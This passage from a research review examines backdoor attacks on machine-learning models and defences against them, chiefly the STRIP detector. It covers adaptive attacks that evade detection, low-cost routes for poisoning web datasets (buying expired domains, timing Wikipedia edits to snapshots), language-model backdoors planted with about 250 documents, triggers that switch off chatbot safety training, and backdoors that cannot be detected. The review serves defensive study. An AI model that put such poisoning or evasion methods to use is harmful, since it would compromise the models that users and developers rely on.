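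When set to wrongly reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP missed 100% of the effective trigger inputs on traffic signs, where the extra feature was simulated rain, and 76% to 79% on faces. Flagging 1% of inputs at random would miss 99% of trigger inputs, so STRIP was useless on the signs and slightly informative on the faces. The trigger was a plain white square, which is normally among the easiest to detect, so the type of backdoor must have caused the failure.

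The paper reports that none of eleven defences was robust, although some partly worked. MM-BD, an offline model check, caught seven of ten backdoored models at first, but none after the team lowered the attack's success rate to about 90%. MOTH, which retrains the model, removed the backdoor in one traffic-sign test, but accuracy on clean signs fell to 47.4%. NTD was not among the eleven. In principle it should cope better than STRIP, because a clean second model would still not match a smiling stranger in sunglasses to the administrator.

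This backdoor restricts the attacker, who needs the extra feature to be present at the right moment. This is easy if the feature is a smile, but the attacker can't control features such as rain.

### Attacks designed to evade detection

Gao and colleagues tested their own defence, STRIP, against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows which defence to evade. They trained a model to give uncertain predictions on blended trigger inputs. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and trigger inputs became similar. However, the clean entropies rose above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum, and no longer followed a normal distribution, so a customer setting the threshold would have seen that something was wrong.

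Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, removed that warning sign. In their test on handwritten digits, the entropies of clean and trigger inputs nearly matched each other and those of the original model, so no threshold could separate clean inputs from trigger inputs. The evasion lowered clean accuracy to 97.36%, from 99.12% for the same attack without it, and the trigger's success rate to 95.16%, from 99.97%. A careful customer might notice the lower accuracy, but this attack alters a model already in service, when the customer may have stopped testing it.

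By 2020 Gao had become more pessimistic. In the review, Gao and colleagues predicted an arms race in which attackers who know about a new defence soon break it, and they listed STRIP among the defences already evaded. Qiu and colleagues went further in 2022, writing that an adaptive attack, once developed, works regardless of the dataset or task.

In 2024 Gao's group published *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses*, about attackers who control training. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, cite it as showing that such an attacker can keep a backdoored model's internal values close to a clean model's. This undermines the assumption that a backdoor leaves a strong, distinctive trace.

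Attackers can also evade STRIP without controlling training. Mo and colleagues tested it against two adaptive attacks that weaken the link between the trigger and the target label by poisoning the data alone. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of trigger inputs caught. On CIFAR10, STRIP scored 97.3% against a basic backdoor but 8.2% and 1.9% against the adaptive attacks. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 trigger inputs and a false alarm rate of 5%, those scores imply that STRIP caught about 45 trigger inputs from the first adaptive attack and 10 from the second, and wrongly flagged about 50 clean inputs each time. Random flagging would have done at least as well. On GTSRB, STRIP scored 11.8% and 6.8% against the adaptive attacks.

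Their results also suggest that Qiu and colleagues overstated how well adaptive attacks carry over between datasets. Against one source-specific attack with an added evasion technique, STRIP scored 94.6% on CIFAR10 but 1.9% on GTSRB, so the attack succeeded only on GTSRB.

Mo and colleagues' new detector scored at least 92.9% against the two adaptive attacks on both datasets. It uses activity from throughout the network and 200 clean examples per class, so it lacks much of the convenience that made STRIP attractive.

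An attacker can also evade STRIP by accepting a less reliable trigger. In the STRIP-ViTA paper, Gao and colleagues tested a public backdoored model whose trigger worked 97.44% of the time, and STRIP missed 7.30% of trigger inputs at 3% false rejection. It missed none on their own image models, whose triggers always worked. They doubted that attackers would deliberately weaken a backdoor, since an adversarial patch could then serve the same purpose without any tampering. But an attacker who can present a trigger repeatedly may not need it to work every time. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) studies attackers who deliberately weaken their backdoors, and reports that the separation STRIP relies on disappears.

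### Recent tests, including language models

Researchers still adapt STRIP to new kinds of model. *SpeechGuard* (2026) uses a version of it to protect speech recognition. *When the World Lies* (2026) applies it to world models, which predict how a machine's surroundings will change, so that the machine can plan its actions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, STRIP scored 1.00 when the trigger was a visible patch and 0.72 when it was a faint pattern added to the image. With eight blends per step, it was too slow for real-time control. A variant that needs less computation scored 1.00 on both triggers, but it compares the model's internal representations, which the original does not need to access.

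STRIP has done worse on language models. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) considers backdoors that switch off a chatbot's safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores a STRIP-style test gave to triggered and clean inputs overlapped heavily. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) responds to the length of the input rather than its content. On Gemma-3-4B, STRIP produced little signal for short inputs but a clear one for longer inputs, largely because the text it adds made the longer inputs long enough to activate the backdoor.

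STRIP treats low entropy as suspicious, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a test in which the poisoned models had higher entropy than the clean ones. The test compared three clean and three poisoned adapters for a language model that classifies text. The clean adapters gave confident answers however the researchers altered the input, with average entropies between 0.088 and 0.263. The poisoned adapters were less confident, with averages between 0.479 and 0.528, because the trigger and the added text favoured different labels. STRIP therefore ranked every clean adapter as more suspect than every poisoned one.

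Six adapters are too few to show how common this is. The paper advises checking whether a backdoor raises or lowers entropy before using STRIP on a new task or type of model. This check requires models already known to be clean or backdoored, and Gao designed STRIP for customers who have none.

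## How other researchers frame the threat

In Gao's work, the victim is usually a customer who receives a model from a trainer who may be dishonest. This threat model comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the supply-chain framing. Other researchers assume a different attacker and often place the defence elsewhere too.

### The dishonest trainer and the planted sample

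In *BadNets*, the user holds back some data and accepts the trained model if its accuracy on that data reaches a target. The trainer cannot see the held-back data or change the architecture, but can do almost anything else, such as adding mislabelled examples, altering the learning rate or setting weights by hand.

Gu and colleagues also considered a user who downloads a model and adapts it. They backdoored a US traffic sign classifier and retrained it on Swedish signs. The trigger still lowered the new model's accuracy by 25% on average, although this doesn't show whether the attacker could choose the model's answer.

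Their remedies apply before deployment: choosing a trustworthy provider, finding ways to guarantee that training was done honestly, and building tools to inspect networks. Gao assumes the same attacker but prefers run-time checks.

Gu and colleagues cite the price of a large Amazon machine as evidence that outsourcing is popular. It rose to $144 an hour two days before a major conference deadline in 2017. This is good evidence that researchers rent hardware, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many people are exposed to a dishonest trainer, because a researcher who runs their own training code on a rented machine is still doing the training themselves.

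Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few labelled samples. They attacked face-recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. Five planted samples created a backdoor that responded to inputs resembling one chosen image. About 50 created a backdoor triggered by a pattern that the attacker could add to many images, with a success rate above 90%.

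Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider, or an intruder who had compromised one member of a company's own data-collection team. This attacker doesn't clearly fit any of Gao's six attack surfaces. In their 2020 review, Gao and colleagues describe data-collection attacks as working without inside access. They classify Chen's attack under outsourcing, next to *BadNets*, and say that in both cases the attacker has access to the training data and the model, although Chen and colleagues explicitly ruled out both kinds of access.

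The misfiling matters in practice because the in-house development that Gao and colleagues recommend would not stop an employee from adding 50 pictures to the company's own dataset.

### Other ways to sort the attacks

Two other surveys from 2020 categorize the threat differently. *Backdoor Learning*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues, distinguishes cases by whether the victim takes a dataset, a training platform or a finished model from a third party. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, by Goldblum and colleagues, concentrates on training data and covers poisoning without triggers as well as backdoors. By comparison, Gao's scheme has separate categories for poisoned libraries, shared training and tampering after deployment.

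Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, classify attacks by several features, including the form of the trigger, whether the planted examples have correct labels, and the stage at which the attacker acts. Under "model modification" they group malicious participants in federated learning, compromised pretrained models and flipped bits in memory, which Gao assigns to three attack surfaces.

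Gao's division is better for working out whom a company has to trust. The newer one makes it easier to choose a defence, because the same remedy often works for everything in a group. For example, filtering the training data can catch mislabelled examples with visible patches, but it is useless against someone who edits the weights. Against weight edits, Abbasi and colleagues recommend tracing where a model came from, auditing its parameters and checking the integrity of the hardware. They want several layers of defence, and they find run-time checks attractive for deployed systems but warn of delays, false alarms and triggers that vary with the input.

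Some attacks also fall into more than one of Gao's categories. A 2023 attack described by Abbasi and colleagues involves both a malicious supplier and tampering after deployment. The attacker supplies a model that looks harmless but is primed so that flipping a single bit during deployment activates a backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues also report a 2025 attack that backdoored a full-precision model by flipping one bit, while the example that Gao and colleagues reviewed required 84.

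### How realistic is "realistic"?

Chen and colleagues call their threat model "more realistic" than earlier ones because the attacker needs less knowledge and access. An attack can be realistic in this sense even if no one has carried it out, so what companies have reported also matters.

In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Gao and co-authors cite Microsoft's interviews with enterprises as showing that backdoor attacks are a major cause for concern. The interviewers, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations which attack on a list would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and four chose "backdoored ML". Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation was supposed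 to pick one.)

These answers show which attack people thought would hurt most, not how likely it was or whether it had happened. The votes for poisoning may have little to do with backdoors, because Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. That attack involved no secret trigger. No one chose the supply chain attack, but this is hard to interpret because the interviewers used the same paper as their example of both that attack and backdoored ML.

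The interviews are better evidence that companies were unprepared. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the interviews, citing the finding that most engineers and incident responders lacked the necessary skills.

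The interviews also show some exposure to the attack surfaces Gao describes. Sixteen organisations built their models with public frameworks, and many security analysts assumed that such frameworks were secure against attacks of this kind. Ten relied on machine learning as a service, although that category included ready-made models as well as outsourced training. The sample leaned towards large, security-conscious organisations in the United States and Europe and included no startups.

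### Reported incidents

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but only five people described an attack on machine learning itself, and only two of those attacks were poisoning. One description was vague. In the other, a partner's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This attack came through the data supply chain, but the respondent described general harm to the models and did not mention a hidden trigger.

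The well-documented attacks on public model repositories involve ordinary malicious code. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One contained code that gave an outsider control of the user's computer when the user loaded the model. JFrog called this a backdoor, but the term referred to access to the computer, not to a trigger the model had learned to respond to. A scan of the file could reveal the code.

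In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open language model, as a demonstration, so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon. The company then uploaded the model to a public repository under a name resembling the original developer's. The edit changed what the model had learned, so a scan for malicious code would not have found it. This was not a backdoor in Gao's sense, because anyone who asked the question would get the false answer.

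Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues wrote in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet attacked a web-scale dataset in the real world. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a working backdoor is hard to notice, but the short record of known attacks does not support the idea that learned backdoors are common.

### Doubts about the attacker's access

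In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared common assumptions about attackers with survey responses from 271 practitioners. They concluded that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Yet only 6.6% of the practitioners said that outsiders could access their training data, and only 4.7% said that outsiders could both access it and submit inputs to the finished model, which an attacker must do to use a trigger.

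But in the same survey, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none. A dataset closed to outsiders can also contain public data. Among practitioners whose training data were inaccessible, at least 42% used some public data, and for 10% it made up more than three quarters of the total.

Grosse and colleagues therefore accept that the standard attacks are possible in practice and object mainly to the quantities they assume. Their results support Gao's concern about pretrained models and collected data more than they support scenarios where an outsider directly edits a company's files. Their objection that attackers would have to poison a large share of the training data is also weaker now, because later researchers found that attacks can work with far less.

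### Poisoning data on the web

In 2020, Gao and colleagues pointed out that data collected from the web is vulnerable to poisoning, citing GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained on web pages that Reddit users had interacted with. Carlini and colleagues later worked out how an attacker could be sure of getting poisoned material into a dataset collected this way.

Their first method exploits the fact that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after somebody compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different pictures at the old addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79%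 of the images in each of the ten datasets studied.

Earlier poisoning attacks succeeded with about 0.01% of the data, but those attackers could also change the captions, while someone who buys a domain controls only the pictures. The $60 is therefore the price of getting material into the dataset, and an attacker might need more material to plant a working backdoor.

The second method targets Wikipedia. Its editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers often train models on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before it copies the page. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site.

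Carlini and colleagues propose defences for when people distribute and download data. A dataset's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, for each picture, and downloaders can reject any picture that no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check. For snapshots, curators can randomise the order of copying or wait for editors to catch malicious changes.

A hash check suits Gao's low-resource defender because it takes little computing power and no knowledge of backdoors. But it rejects pictures that a website has merely resized, and it doesn't catch material that was already malicious when the maintainers compiled the list.

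### How few documents are enough

For language models, the main question was whether poisoning gets harder as datasets grow. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, the largest models should be the safest. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

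They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

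The table compares these figures with earlier results. The attacks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the range is striking.

| Attack | Planted examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a square, from the STRIP paper | 600 | 1.2% | Trigger worked 99.86% of the time |
| Malware, Severi and colleagues | 6,000 | 1% | Accuracy on marked malware fell below 3% |
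| Faces, Chen and colleagues | About 50 | About 0.008% | Trigger worked over 90% of the time |
| Smallest language model, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Largest language model, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish after the trigger |

Percentages can therefore make an attack look much harder than it is. If the same holds for malware classifiers, an attacker might need to poison far fewer than 1% of the files in a commercial training set, but Souly and colleagues tested only language models.

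Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that would do less damage than many others. Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, to answer dangerous requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They note that fine-tuning data often come from contractors, and that researchers know less about how easily an attacker could infiltrate those contractors.

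Two things could make a real attack harder. The researchers put their documents straight into the training set, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

### Where Gao's scheme fits language models poorly

These findings most strongly support Gao's view of data collection as an attack surface. Most of the text used to train a language model is unlabeled, so an attacker does not need the "clean-label" methods that get planted images past a human annotator.

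Other researchers' work also complicates Gao and colleagues' account of the pretrained attack surface, which mostly concerns an attacker who publishes a malicious model. An honest company could train a language model on poisoned web pages and pass the backdoor on to everyone who adapts the model. Checking the company's reputation would not help, because the company would not know about the backdoor.

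Some of Gao's definitions are also hard to apply to chatbots. Gao's definition of attack success rate assumes that the model sorts inputs into classes, but a chatbot doesn't do this when it writes gibberish or answers a dangerous request. Souly and colleagues had to measure the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. The distinction between source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors also depends on classes.

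Language models take in untrusted material at more points than image classifiers do. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) cite attacks through human feedback on a model's answers, through the merging of several models, and through documents or memories that a model consults while running. Attacks through documents or memories happen after deployment but don't change the model's weights, whereas Gao's post-deployment attack surface concerns changes to the weights. Human feedback could count as collected data, but it comes from different people than web pages do and reaches the model at a different stage.

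### Backdoors that no inspection of the weights can find

All the defences so far assume that a backdoor leaves something to find. The 2022 paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* challenged this assumption. However, its constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer when the customer can see the weights. They also hide the backdoor only from defenders with limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

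In these networks, the first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A of random values, which compresses it to m numbers. The matrix stays fixed during training. A dishonest trainer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a secret pattern z, a list of n entries that are each +1 or −1.
2. Draw the matrix A at random, but in such a way that Az is almost zero.
3. Train the rest of the network honestly.

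The trainer can now add z to any input x without much effect on the first layer, because

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive almost the same numbers, so the output barely changes even though the trigger has changed the input. Unlike Gao's black-framed glasses, which change the output, this trigger could let an attacker hide a change that the model should detect.

The proof first shows that the backdoored models are statistically close to honest ones. Even a defender with every weight and unlimited computing power can tell them apart with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is small when the first layer compresses the input heavily. It then shows that nobody without z can find a comparable pair of inputs in a reasonable time, and that the trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). This second part assumes that certain problems about lattices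 (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, the same kind of assumption that post-quantum cryptography relies on.

The result also requires whole-number inputs within a fixed range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The last condition excludes most ordinary classifiers, including one that ends by producing just ten scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that turns pictures of clothing into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each picture's content. With a separate classifier added, the network was about 89% accurate.

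Bogdanov and colleagues' test shows that the construction can work alongside useful training, but it does not show that the guarantee is strong at this size. The network compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. A bound that large rules out very little, and they leave the exact calculation for real networks to future work. They also cite two papers from May 2026 that describe attacks on more practical image classifiers, with weaker guarantees of undetectability.

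For networks that meet the conditions, the theorem directly limits offline inspection of the model. Offline inspection of the data would also fail, because the trainer does not poison any data. The theorem does not cover run-time inspection in general, because it compares models and not the inputs an attacker later presents. A defender who somehow obtained both an original input and its altered version could recover z by subtracting one from the other.

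But STRIP would still fail. Blending an altered picture with a clean one adds only a fraction of z, which the first layer again almost cancels. The model's predictions, and therefore their entropy, would be nearly the same as for the unaltered picture. A second model with a different first layer would not cancel z, so NTD is more likely to work, though nobody has tested it on this backdoor.

The customer can also prevent this particular attack with almost no effort by generating the random first layer and requiring the trainer to use it. The trainer has to choose A and z together for the attack to work, and the proof implies that finding a suitable z for a matrix someone else has chosen is too hard. The customer could confirm that the trainer complied by comparing the finished model's first layer with their own copy.
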